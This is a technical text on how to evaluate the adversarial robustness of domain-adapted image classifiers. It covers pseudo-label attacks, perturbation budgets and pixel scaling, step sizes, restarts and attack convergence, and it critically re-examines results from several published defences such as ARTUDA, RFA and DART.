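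True labels also fit the definition of robust accuracy, in which the worst-case perturbation maximises the loss for the true category. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) define the adversarial loss on the target domain in the same way in *DART* (a different method from the DART of Huang and colleagues). A training algorithm cannot compute this loss, so they bound it with a version of Ben-David's theorem that replaces the clean target images with worst-case altered ones. This bound is not fully computable either, because it includes the combined error of the best single classifier, which depends on target labels.

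Training usually substitutes pseudo-labels for the missing target labels. *Exploring Robustness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* described their noise in 2021, and *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* still names it as a main obstacle in 2026. The latter's method accepts a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which it lowers as training proceeds. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust* (2026) avoids pseudo-label noise by assuming a small number of labelled target samples, which is enough for ordinary adversarial training. The lack of target labels in training is not a reason to withhold them from a test attack.

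An attacker who alters a photograph of a mug normally knows that it shows a mug, so an attack that requires labels can be realistic. Zhang and colleagues call such attacks unrealistic for domain adaptation because the target domain has no labels. But the developer lacks labels because labelling thousands of images is expensive, and an attacker with a handful of images can label them by hand.

### When the pseudo-label is wrong

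Suppose the pseudo-labels are the tested model's own predictions on the clean images, fixed before the attack begins. The pseudo-label matches the true label on every image the model classifies correctly, so an attack using pseudo-labels differs from one using true labels only on images the model already gets wrong.

A model might give a picture of a mug a 50% probability of being a bucket and a 40% probability of being a mug. An attack with the true label lowers the probability of "mug", and the answer stays wrong. If the attack uses the pseudo-label instead, it lowers the probability of "bucket", which may make "mug" the top prediction, and the evaluator then records a correct answer under attack.

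A pseudo-label attack can thus inflate robust accuracy by at most the clean error rate, compared with a true-label attack at the same settings. For the undefended DANN of Lo and Patel, that limit is 2.0 points on DSLR to Webcam but 45.5 points on Art to Clipart. The inflation disappears if an image counts as robust only when the model classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly, and the two attacks then give the same figure. This rule follows from the worst-case definition because the clean image is itself within the budget.

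Pseudo-labels from another model cause a different error. If the tested model correctly predicts "mug" but the pseudo-label is "bucket", the attack lowers the already low probability of "bucket" and leaves "mug" as the prediction. The image then counts as robust although the attack never targeted the correct answer. Updating the pseudo-label at every step is no better, because once the prediction flips from "mug" to "bucket", the next step pushes it away from "bucket", possibly back to "mug".

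### True against pseudo-labels on Office-Home

Huang and colleagues argue that wrong pseudo-labels matter little, since an attack is meant to produce a wrong answer anyway. They tested this on the twelve Office-Home tasks, using CDAN with their DART defence. Robust accuracy averaged 66.6% with pseudo-labels and 66.8% with true labels.

Huang and colleagues do not make clear whether the labels differed in the training attacks, the test attacks or both. Clean accuracy differs between the two conditions on eleven of the twelve tasks, and a test attack cannot change clean accuracy, so the models must have been different. The pseudo-label results are also identical, task by task, to the main Office-Home results, for which they say they used pseudo-labels in training and true labels in testing. Both conditions therefore probably used true labels in the test, and only the training attacks differed.

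On that reading, better labels for the training attacks did not clearly help this method on this benchmark. True labels gave higher robust accuracy on six tasks and lower on six, with differences from −1.1 to +1.8 points. The experiment provides no evidence that a test with pseudo-labels would give the same accuracy as one with true labels.

It also does not show that pseudo-labels are generally harmless in training. DART uses the pseudo-label only to craft the attack, and trains the model to match a frozen model's predictions. Lo and Patel's pseudo-label training also used the pseudo-labels as training targets, and the model lost more than half of its clean accuracy.

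In the Office-Home results, robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy on four tasks in each condition, which is hard to explain. With true labels, the model classified 71.3% of clean images correctly on Art to Real-World, but 74.7% of attacked ones. An attack given the correct labels should rarely turn wrong predictions into right ones. Pseudo-labels in the test attack or gradients from the wrong model could produce this pattern. Until someone explains it, a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence about the effect of labels.

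### The pseudo-label FGSM

Zhang and colleagues built their view of the attacker into an attack called PL-FGSM, published in August 2021. Despite its name, it takes many steps. In each one it adds $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{PL}})$ to the image and clips the result to the budget. The loss is

$$L_{\text{PL}} = L_{\text{classifier}} + L_{\text{transfer}} + \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} L_y\big(G(x_i^t),\,\hat{y}_i^t\big)$$

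The first two terms are the UDA method's classification and alignment losses. The last is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on the $n_t$ target images and their pseudo-labels $\hat{y}_i^t$.

They attacked DAN, DANN and CDAN with 40 iterations and values of ε from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.01 accuracy mostly fell by less than 10%, and at 0.1 the images were already blurred, so they concentrated on 0.05. Averaged over the six Office-31 tasks, the accuracies in per cent at that setting were:

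| Model | Clean | Untargeted PL-FGSM | Targeted PL-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 81.9 | 41.2 | 35.2 |
| DANN | 84.1 | 34.8 | 28.0 |
| CDAN | 87.7 | 39.1 | 28.9 |

The targeted attack moves each image towards the class the model considers least likely, so it does not need the correct label. It lowered accuracy more than the untargeted attack did on all three models. Any altered image that the model misclassifies also counts as an untargeted success, so the untargeted attack on CDAN failed to find damaging changes that existed for at least a tenth of the images.

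A comparison with Lo and Patel suggests that it missed many more. On DSLR to Webcam, PL-FGSM reduced DANN's accuracy from 98.2% to 42.8%, while three steps of PGD with a budget of 3 reduced the accuracy of Lo and Patel's DANN from 98.0% to 0.9%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues' budget of 0.05 corresponds to about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255, more than four times Lo and Patel's budget.

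Wrong pseudo-labels cannot explain this weakness. DANN misclassified only 1.8% of the clean Webcam images, so wrong labels could add at most 1.8 points to the accuracy left after the attack. On Webcam to DSLR, DANN classified every clean image correctly, so if the pseudo-labels are its own predictions, they were all correct. PL-FGSM still left 30.1% accuracy there. The weakness must come from the loss, the code or the step size, which the listed settings do not give separately.

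Zhang and colleagues also rank the models, and suggest that CDAN is more robust than DANN because it adapts better. The evidence for this is weak because accuracy fell by similar amounts, 49.2 points for DANN and 48.6 for CDAN, and each model faced a different attack, since $L_{\text{transfer}}$ differs between UDA methods.

### The path of the gradient

To classify an image, an adapted network passes it through the feature extractor $F$ and then the classifier $C$. Writing $z = C(F(x))$ for the output scores, the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient as

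$$\nabla_x L(z,y) = J_F(x)^{\top}\, J_C\big(F(x)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(z,y)$$

where $J_F$ and $J_C$ are the matrices of partial derivatives of the two parts. Backpropagation works through the product from right to left, from the loss to the scores, then to the features, and finally to the pixels.

The domain discriminator does not appear in this formula because it receives the features on a separate branch that does not feed into the category scores. It shaped the feature extractor's weights during training, but deleting it afterwards would not change any prediction or any gradient of the classification loss. This also holds for CDAN, whose discriminator receives the predicted category but passes no output to the classifier.

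PL-FGSM includes the discriminator again through $L_{\text{transfer}}$. Suppose that for some pixel value the cross-entropy has a gradient of 0.2 and the domain loss a gradient of −0.5. The sum is −0.3, so the attack lowers the value, although raising it would have done more damage to the classification. For DANN the domain term may even help the model, because an image that raises the discriminator's loss has features more like those of the source, where the classifier had labels to learn from. If the code leaves the gradient reversal layer in place, the domain term's gradient has the opposite sign. In both cases the attack uses part of its budget on something other than changing the predicted category. Zhang and colleagues give no results without the domain term, so it is unknown how much of the surviving accuracy is due to it.

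The attack also leaves out other components used only in training, such as the robust ImageNet models whose features RFA imitates. Huang and colleagues' DART involves two complete classifiers, the frozen UDA model and the robust model trained from it. The test is of the robust model, so the attack has to use that model's gradients. Huang and colleagues write the attack as maximising the loss of $g$, which they define as "the UDA classifier", and they specify the labels, budget and steps for the test but not which model they attacked. If they computed the adversarial test images on the frozen model, their results would be for a transfer-based black-box attack and would probably overstate white-box robustness.

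### Batch normalisation at test time

Even with the right model and the right loss, one software setting can spoil the gradient. The ResNets in these studies contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $u$ using a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat{u} = \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\eta}}+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. In inference mode, it uses running averages stored during training.

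How developers group images into batches can considerably affect an adapted model's accuracy. Lo and Patel trained four versions of one defence with the same kinds of images and the same loss, changing only which images shared a batch. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 73.0%, and accuracy under FGSM from 35.5% to 41.4%. They suggest that the mean and variance shared within a batch transfer some label information from source images to target images.

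Sharing batch statistics across images breaks the threat model of a robustness test, in which an attacker changes one image and checks whether its prediction changes. In training mode, the prediction and its gradient also depend on the other images in the batch. Suppose an attack raises some feature by 0.5 in every image of a batch. In training mode, the batch mean also rises by 0.5, and subtracting it cancels the shift. In inference mode, the stored mean stays the same, so the shift reaches the next layer. A model that looks robust in training mode may therefore fail on a single attacked image.

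Standard implementations also update the running averages on every forward pass in training mode. A 20-step attack therefore updates the stored statistics with 20 altered versions of each batch, and the evaluator tests a different model from the one that training produced. Switching the network to inference mode before the attack, and keeping it there for the final predictions, prevents both problems. The switch does not block gradients, so it does not weaken the attack. If the attack ran in training mode and only the scoring in inference mode, the attacker would optimise the images against a slightly different function, and robust accuracy would probably be too high.

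An adapted model's stored averages may mix source, target and attacked images in proportions that depend on the training batches. The evaluator should keep the statistics the model would use in deployment and not recompute them from the attacked test set.

### Testing on the images used for adaptation

UDA studies often test a model on the same unlabelled target images it was trained on, because the algorithm never sees the target labels. This is called transductive testing, and it differs from ordinary supervised learning, where developers keep test images out of training. Huang and colleagues state that they used the entire target set for both robustness training and testing. Awais and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on the attacked target dataset, which they denote by $D_t$, the same symbol they use for the unlabelled data in adaptation.

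Transductive testing suits a task in which the developer only wants labels for a fixed collection of images. It is less informative about a classifier that will receive new photographs, especially when the defence trains on attacked target images. RFA uses only clean target images, whereas DART generates attacks on each target image during training and trains the model to resist them. DART's robust accuracy is therefore measured on images that the model has already trained on in attacked form.

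An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how far such a figure can be from performance on new data. To examine the influence of the frozen model, they trained one with the true target labels of Office-31, which a real UDA user would not have. Clean target accuracy then reached 100%. Because the training and test images were the same, the result shows that the network can fit the target set, but gives almost no evidence of how it would classify new images. The effect is likely to be smaller without target labels, because the model cannot memorise labels it never receives. But it can still learn to keep its predictions stable around particular images, and that stability may not extend to others.

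An evaluator can measure the gap by withholding some target images from adaptation and reporting robust accuracy separately for the withheld images and the rest. This is easy on VisDA, which has tens of thousands of photographs. It is harder on Office-31, because the DSLR domain has only 498 images. Withholding a fifth of them gives a test set of about 100 images, for which the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about five percentage points. The evaluator could instead split the domain into five parts, train five models that each leave out a different part, and test each model on the part it has not seen. This tests every image but takes five times as much training.

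## Choosing the size of the perturbation

Evaluators of adapted models have used perturbation limits of 3, 2/255, 0.05 and 0.1. To tell which of these is the largest, you need to know the norm, the pixel scale, and whether the limit applies before or after the network's preprocessing.

### Norm, pixel scale and normalisation

The L-infinity norm limits the largest change to any single value. The other common choice, the L2 norm, limits the combined size of all the changes:

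$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 3 lets an attacker change nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, or change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.0077 each, which is about 2/255. An L-infinity budget of 3 would not limit the attacker, because no value can change by more than 1.

Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most software divides them by 255 before use. An L-infinity budget of 3 on the file's scale is therefore 3/255, or 0.0118, on the scale of 0 to 1. A budget of 0.1 on the scale of 0 to 1 is 25.5 on the file's scale.

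Networks trained on ImageNet usually need one more step. The preprocessing code subtracts a mean $m$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $s$:

$$x' = \frac{x-m}{s}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{s}$$

Normalisation divides the difference between two images by $s$, since the mean cancels out. With $s = 0.225$, a change is 4.4 times as large after normalisation as before. A limit of 0.1 on the normalised values thus allows a pixel change of only 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225, or about 5.7/255.

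| Stated budget | Values it applies to | Pixel change, scale 0 to 1 | Pixel change, scale 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.0118 | 3 |
| 0.1 | Pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | Normalised | 0.0225 | 5.7 |
| 3/255 | Normalised | 0.0026 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Normalised | 0.675 | 172 |

Mistaking a 0–1 pixel scale for 0–255 makes the perturbation size wrong by a factor of 255, which usually produces results absurd enough to notice. An error of a factor of 4.4 is harder to spot, because both readings of 0.1 (the budget Huang and colleagues use) are plausible.

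Normalisation can also break the clipping step. ImageNet's blue channel has a mean of about 0.406, and its normalised values run from −1.80 to 2.64. If the attack code clips them to between 0 and 1, every blue value ends up between 104 and 161 on the original 0–255 scale, which badly damages the image even before any perturbation is added. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, and backpropagation passes through the extra layer like any other.

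Two quick tests catch most mistakes of this kind. Accuracy under an attack with a budget of zero should equal the clean accuracy. If the evaluator converts some attacked images back to the 0 to 255 scale, the largest difference from the originals should match the stated budget.

### The budget of 3 in ARTUDA and RFA

Lo and Patel write "ε = 3" with the L-infinity norm, as do Awais and colleagues. Neither group specifies the pixel scale or whether the limit applies before normalisation, but their results narrow down the possibilities.

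If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 would place no limit on the attack. This is implausible, because Lo and Patel report that unlimited attacks reduce accuracy to 0.0% on all three of their datasets, whereas ARTUDA keeps 44.3% on VisDA under PGD with a budget of 3. A budget of 3 on normalised values is almost as implausible, because the attacker could then turn any image a uniform grey, and ARTUDA could hardly keep 92.5% accuracy on a task with 31 categories.

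Awais and colleagues' list of pre-training budgets provides another clue. It has L-infinity values of 2, 4 and 8, which make sense only on a scale of 0 to 255, and L2 values of 3 and 5, which make sense only on a scale of 0 to 1. On the larger scale, an L2 budget of 3, spread evenly, would change each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. Training against so small a change could not plausibly have raised DANN's robust accuracy on VisDA from zero to 36.6%, as pre-training with that budget did. The list therefore almost certainly mixes two scales, and the L-infinity test budget of 3 most likely means 3/255.

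Normalisation could also have changed the budget. If either group's code divided 3 by 255 and then applied the limit to normalised values, the real budget was about 0.7/255, less than a quarter of the assumed 3/255. Neither paper rules this out, so 3/255 is the most likely reading but not a certain one. Wang and colleagues write their budgets as 2/255 and 8/255, which at least makes the scale clear.

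### Training budget and test budget

Adversarial training also has a perturbation budget, which can differ from the test budget. Lo and Patel use 3 for both. Wang and colleagues also test at the training budget unless they state otherwise, so their results for 2/255 and 8/255 come from models trained at different budgets and do not show how a single model responds as the test budget increases.

Testing at the training budget shows whether the defence works against perturbations of the size it was trained to resist. Testing at smaller budgets can show that the training budget was too large. A model trained at 8 often loses a lot of clean accuracy, so a model trained at 2 may do better against an attacker who can only change pixels by 2. Testing above the training budget shows whether robustness declines gradually or disappears just beyond that budget. Readers need to know both the training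 and test budgets to draw any of these conclusions from a robust accuracy.

Awais and colleagues varied the budget of their robust ImageNet pre-training and kept the test fixed at 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 3. These are their VisDA results in per cent for three UDA algorithms, with L-infinity pre-training:

| Pre-training budget | DAN clean | DAN robust | DANN clean | DANN robust | MDD clean | MDD robust |
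|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 70.3 | 36.6 | 67.7 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 48.7 | 20.0 | 65.8 | 38.2 | 61.0 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 42.2 | 22.1 | 63.5 | 37.4 | 52.8 | 32.1 |

In all 18 combinations of six training algorithms and three benchmarks, clean accuracy fell with every increase in the pre-training budget. Robust accuracy was highest at a budget of 4 in 13 of them, with one tie between 4 and 8. A training budget slightly above the test budget seems to leave a useful margin, while a budget of 8 usually loses more clean accuracy than it gains in robust accuracy. This may not hold for defences like ARTUDA, whose adversarial training uses the target images. It is also unknown whether the models pre-trained at 8 would have done best in a test at 8.

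The main results of Awais and colleagues include only the pre-training budget that gave the highest robust accuracy for each algorithm and benchmark, without saying which budget it was. For DAN on VisDA it was 8, which lowered clean accuracy by 19.6 points and gave 22.1% robust accuracy. A budget of 2 would have lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 points and given 18.2% robust accuracy. Someone who knows only the test budget would attribute the whole loss of clean accuracy to robust pre-training in general, when more than half of it came from choosing 8 over 2.

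RFA involves five training budgets. The network it adapts was pre-trained with a budget of 1, and the four robust models it imitates were trained with L-infinity budgets of 2 and 4 and L2 budgets of 3 and 5. An evaluation of such a method should list all of them.

### Accuracy curves

Repeating the test at several budgets gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $i$, with $r_i = 0$ if the clean image is already misclassified. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $r_i > \varepsilon$. The curve starts at clean accuracy and cannot rise, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If a measured curve rises, the attack at the larger budget missed changes that the attack at the smaller budget found. The evaluator can correct this by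 counting any image misclassified at one budget as misclassified at all larger ones.

Lo and Patel plot accuracy under PGD against the perturbation budget ε for natural training, PGD-AT, TRADES and ARTUDA. Accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows, and they report that ARTUDA stays ahead of the other three throughout. On VisDA, however, the naturally trained model beats ARTUDA on clean images but falls almost to zero at a budget of 3, so ARTUDA's lead over it must begin somewhere between 0 and 3.

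Crossing curves can also reverse the ranking of two defences between budgets that are both in common use. Suppose that two models classify the same ten images:

- Model A gets one clean image wrong. The smallest damaging change is 2.5 for two images, 3.5 for three, 4.5 for two and 5.5 for two.
- Model B gets three clean images wrong. The smallest damaging change is 2.5 for one image, 3.5 for one, 6.5 for two and 9 for three.

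Counting the images that survive each budget gives these accuracies:

| Budget (out of 255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 30% |

Model A would look better in a study that tested only at a budget of 3, and model B in one that tested only at 4. Both results would be correct, because which model is better depends on how much the attacker can change the input. Averaging over several budgets would hide this.

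### The unbounded attack

At the largest perturbation size on the curve, the attacker can change every pixel to any value. The attacker can therefore replace a photograph of a mug with one of a bucket, and any model that recognises buckets should then stop classifying the image as a mug. Accuracy at this size doesn't measure the model's robustness, because the image's true category can change, but it does test the attack. If accuracy stays well above zero, the attack is failing to find changes that must exist.

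The cause may be that the model's gradients are useless to the attacker, that the code clips the image wrongly, or that the attack is too short. Twenty steps of 1/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, however large the budget is. Lo and Patel include the unbounded attack in their appendix as a sanity check, and it gives 0.0% on all three datasets, as a working attack should.

However, even a very inefficient attack can pass this test, because it can use the whole pixel range to fool the model. With a budget of 3/255, the same attack might miss most of the damaging changes. Zero accuracy at the full range therefore rules out a completely broken attack, but it does not show how close the measured accuracy at small budgets is to the true worst case.

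### Recent budgets and the reasons for them

Work on fine-tuned models has largely settled on L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, describe these budgets as standard because the changes should be imperceptible. They also trained at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In one comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of a robustly pre-trained image network on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, using either FGSM or seven-step PGD to generate the training images. At 8/255 the FGSM-trained model was only 0.3 points less robust than the PGD-trained one, but at 16/255 it was 10.0 points less robust. At 24/255 neither method produced a good model. The finding that FGSM training is almost as good as PGD training, though it needs less computation, thus holds at the standard budgets but not well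 above them.

Visibility is a reasonable but imprecise basis for choosing a budget, because whether a person notices a change of 8 depends on the image. Awais and colleagues and Lo and Patel give no reason for choosing 3, but it is still a sensible choice for comparisons with their results, since figures obtained with different budgets aren't comparable.

The budget should also be large enough to make the test difficult, and how large that is depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues attacked undefended DANN models at 2/255 with 20 steps of PGD. On VisDA, averaged over both directions of adaptation, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 0.6%. On five collections of handwritten, printed and house-number digits, it fell only from 69.9% to 53.9%. A budget of 2/255 therefore separates good defences from bad ones far better on VisDA than on digits. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3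 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 76.5/255, which would make most photographs hard to recognise.

If the application sets no clear limit on the attacker, the evaluator can test every model at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, measured on pixels before normalisation, and also at the perturbation size used in adversarial training if it is not one of these. This takes three or four times as much computation as testing at one size. For a defence that needed adversarial training, that is usually small compared with the computation used to train the model.

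## Choosing the number of iterations and the step size

An iterative attack can miss damaging changes simply because it stops too early. Each step moves a pixel value by at most the step size $\alpha$, so after $k$ steps from the clean image, the change $\delta_j$ to any pixel value satisfies

$$|\delta_j| \le \min(\varepsilon,\; k\alpha)$$

With a perturbation budget of ε = 3, three steps of 0.5 can change an input value by at most 1.5. An evaluator who reports the result for ε = 3 has therefore tested the model only up to ε = 1.5.

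### Reach from a random start

PGD needs more steps than this rule suggests because it starts at a random point. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 3$, a value that starts at −3 must move 6 to reach +3, so $k\alpha$ must be at least $2\varepsilon$ before every value can reach either edge. The table below shows how a three-step attack performs with this budget, assuming that the starting values are spread evenly between −3 and 3 and that the gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

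| Step size | Largest change from a clean start | Average change from a random start, in the gradient's direction | Share of values that reach the edge from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

A random start weakens a very short attack unless the steps are large. A long attack avoids this problem because it has enough steps to move every value across its whole range.

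*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps cover too little of the perturbation budget. An earlier conference paper by the same group had found PGD weaker than FGSM against classifiers of cybersecurity data, and reviewers objected that an iterative version of FGSM should be stronger. The group then ran ten steps of PGD at five step sizes between 0.005 and 0.10. The attack became stronger as the step size grew, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05. At the conventional step size of 0.01, ten steps cover a distance of 0.1, only a third of a budget of 0.30.

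The group recommends a step size of $\varepsilon/k$ for each budget, as in the original MI-FGSM. If the gradient changes sign even once, part of the budget goes unused. This is why I-FGSM with five steps of 0.6 stopped short of the maximum in the two-pixel example.

### Steps that are too large

Larger steps let an attack move farther in the same number of iterations, but they make the search coarser. Suppose a model misclassifies an image only if one pixel value rises by between 0.4 and 1.6, and the loss peaks at a rise of 1 and falls off equally on both sides. An attack with steps of 2 alternates between 0 and 2 and never lands in that range, while an attack with steps of 0.5 lands there on its first step. With a step size of $2\varepsilon$ or more, every value with a non-zero gradient jumps to an edge of its allowed range, so the attack only tries combinations of extreme values.

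*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, measured how step size affects the success of ten-step PGD. It defined success as the percentage fall in AUROC, a score for how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, AUROC fell by 64.8% at a step size of 0.01, 57.6% at 0.03 and 40.1% at 0.05. With a budget of 16/255, the best step size was 0.03, so a good step size for one budget may be a poor one for another. These were transfer-based black-box attacks, computed on a group of detectors and applied to one outside the group. The results also depend on how well the changes transferred, so the best step size in a white-box test could be different.

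The choice of which image to score also matters more when steps are large. The attack may jump back and forth, passing through an image that fools the model but ending on one that does not. If the evaluator checks only the last image, the model appears robust even though the attack succeeded at an earlier step. Checking the prediction at every step avoids this mistake and adds almost no computation, since the attack already computes the model's output to get the gradient.

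### Random restarts

A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point, and an image then counts as robust only if every run fails. If each run independently misses an existing damaging change with probability $q$, all $r$ runs miss it with probability $q^r$. In the two-pixel example, where an attack with very small steps reached the wrong corner from two ninths of the starting points, two runs would both fail about 5% of the time and five runs would all fail about 0.05% of the time.

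Restarts help much less when every run fails for the same reason. If the steps are too small, no run can move far from its starting point, and if the model's gradients are zero, ten restarts only test ten random perturbations. Restarts also add little when most starting points lead to equally high losses, as Mądry and colleagues found with 100,000 starts per image.

When an attack is run from several random starts, the evaluator should keep the most damaging result for each image, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends, rather than average the accuracies of the runs. The same applies when combining different attacks. *RAID* averages over three random starts, so its results describe a typical run rather than the worst case.

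### Signs of convergence

An attack has converged when more steps no longer change the result. The same checklist suggests doubling the number of iterations to confirm that the attack does not succeed more often, plotting its success against the number of iterations, and trying other step sizes.

With a fixed step size, one long run gives the accuracy at every number of steps up to its length. The evaluator records the step at which the model first misclassifies each image, and the accuracy after $k$ steps is the share of images that have not yet failed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records these first failures for a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. A naturally trained model mostly failed right after the first step. For a model adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, the failures were spread across the attack, while a model trained at 0.2 withstood all 20 steps on many images.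 The average loss rose similarly for the adversarially trained models, so a plot of the loss would not have shown this difference. If images are still failing in the last few steps, a longer attack will probably cause more misclassifications.

An attack can stop improving even though more damaging changes to the input exist. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on networks trained with PGD-AT and TRADES, using seven fixed step sizes from a hundredth of the perturbation budget to twice the budget. Except at extremely small step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, below the level that their own adaptive attack reached. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Once the loss has levelled off, more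 steps of the same size will not help, but a different step size might.

### RFA from 10 to 100 steps

Awais and colleagues attacked three VisDA-2017 models with FGSM and with PGD at increasing numbers of steps. The baseline is a UDA model without a defence. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.20 | 41.15 | 11.82 | 4.03 | 3.24 | 3.06 |
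| Robust pre-training | 71.95 | 63.23 | 39.54 | 28.21 | 25.55 | 24.69 |
| RFA | 73.45 | 67.87 | 42.25 | 40.87 | 40.28 | 40.11 |

After 10 steps, RFA leads robust pre-training by only 2.7 points. Its lead grows to 12.7 points at 20 steps and 15.4 at 100, because robust pre-training loses 14.9 points between 10 and 100 steps while RFA loses 2.1.

Awais and colleagues interpret the RFA results as a sign that the attack converged. This is reasonable for RFA, which loses only 0.8 points when the attack goes from 20 to 100 steps. Robust pre-training loses 3.5 points over the same range, including 0.9 between 50 and 100 steps, so the attack had not converged on it at 20 steps, the number they use for their main results.

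The table also shows that comparing results from different attacks is misleading. The undefended baseline has 41.15% accuracy under FGSM, while robust pre-training has 28.21% and RFA has 40.87% under PGD-20. Someone who took the baseline's figure from an FGSM study and the other two from a PGD study would conclude that the baseline was the most robust of the three.

The ten-step attack could probably use its full perturbation budget but needed many more steps to find the input changes that fool the robustly pre-trained model. Awais and colleagues do not give the step size, so the steps may instead have been too small to use the full budget. However, that would have weakened the attack on all three models, and ten steps caused 94% of the drop from clean accuracy that 100 steps caused for RFA, compared with 87% for the baseline and 69% for robust pre-training.

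RFA's 15.4-point lead applies only to this pair of models. Their clean accuracies differ from those in the main results, so they are different models. The table's RFA figures match those of a model from Awais and colleagues' comparison of one robust teacher network with several. The table's robustly pre-trained model probably had a smaller pre-training budget than the one in the main results, since its clean accuracy is higher than that of any MDD model Awais and colleagues pre-trained at a budget of 2 or more. In the main results, robust pre-training has 67.72% clean accuracy and 39.50% under PGD-20, while RFA has 72.90% and 47.66%, a lead of 8.2 points under PGD-20. The real lead is larger if the attack converges as slowly on that robustly pre-trained model as on the one in the table.

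### ARTUDA at three and at twenty steps

Lo and Patel report results for their DANN models on VisDA-2017 with both three and 20 steps of PGD. The clean accuracies match, so both sets of results presumably come from the same models. The last column gives the drop in accuracy after three steps as a share of the drop after 20, again measured from clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean | PGD-3 | PGD-20 | Points lost from 3 to 20 steps | Share of damage done in three steps |
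|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 73.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 99% |
| PGD-AT | 60.5 | 21.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 83% |
| TRADES | 64.0 | 29.7 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 77% |
| ARTUDA | 65.5 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 3.6 | 85% |

Lo and Patel plot accuracy against the number of iterations and observe that the attack hardly gets stronger beyond three steps. The figures above do not support this for the two older defences, which both lose more than a third of their robust accuracy under the longer attack. ARTUDA loses 3.6 points, which fits the claim better but is still more than the difference between many competing methods. The ranking stays the same, but ARTUDA's lead over TRADES grows from 14.6 to 21.3 points, so the shorter attack understated the better defence's advantage, as with RFA.

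The additional steps may not be the whole explanation, because Lo and Patel do not give the step size for either attack. If the three-step attack took steps of 1 from a random start, it could use only about three quarters of its budget on average, while 20 such steps could use all of it. If accuracy also falls roughly in a straight line as the perturbation grows, the three-step attack would do about three quarters of the full damage to each model, which is close to the 77% to 85% in the table for the three defended models. The undefended model does not fit this pattern, but its accuracy is so low that even a limited attack brings it almost to zero.

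This is only a rough consistency check, since the true curves need not be straight. The same pattern could come from a smaller step size in the three-step attack, or from a longer search finding damaging changes that three steps would miss even if they could cover the full allowed range. An evaluator could separate these causes by running three steps of size 2, which can take every pixel value to either edge of that range. If accuracy then came close to the 20-step figures, the three-step attack's limited range would explain most of the gap. Lo and Patel's plot would also be easier to reconcile with their other results if they had used larger steps for its shorter attacks.

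Lo and Patel ran the 20-step attack to compare ARTUDA with the defences of Awais and colleagues. On DANN, ARTUDA scored 40.7%, robust pre-training 38.2% and RFA 34.1%, and the last two figures match those in Awais and colleagues' paper. Using ARTUDA's three-step result of 44.3% would have increased its lead over robust pre-training from 2.5 points to 6.1. Even the smaller lead is uncertain, because the two groups may have used different step sizes, and 20 steps were too few for the robustly pre-trained model that Awais and colleagues attacked with more steps.

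### How APGD adapts its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD in AutoAttack, so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size. The evaluator sets only the number of iterations $N$. APGD begins with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to take any pixel value across its whole range in one step. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

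1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

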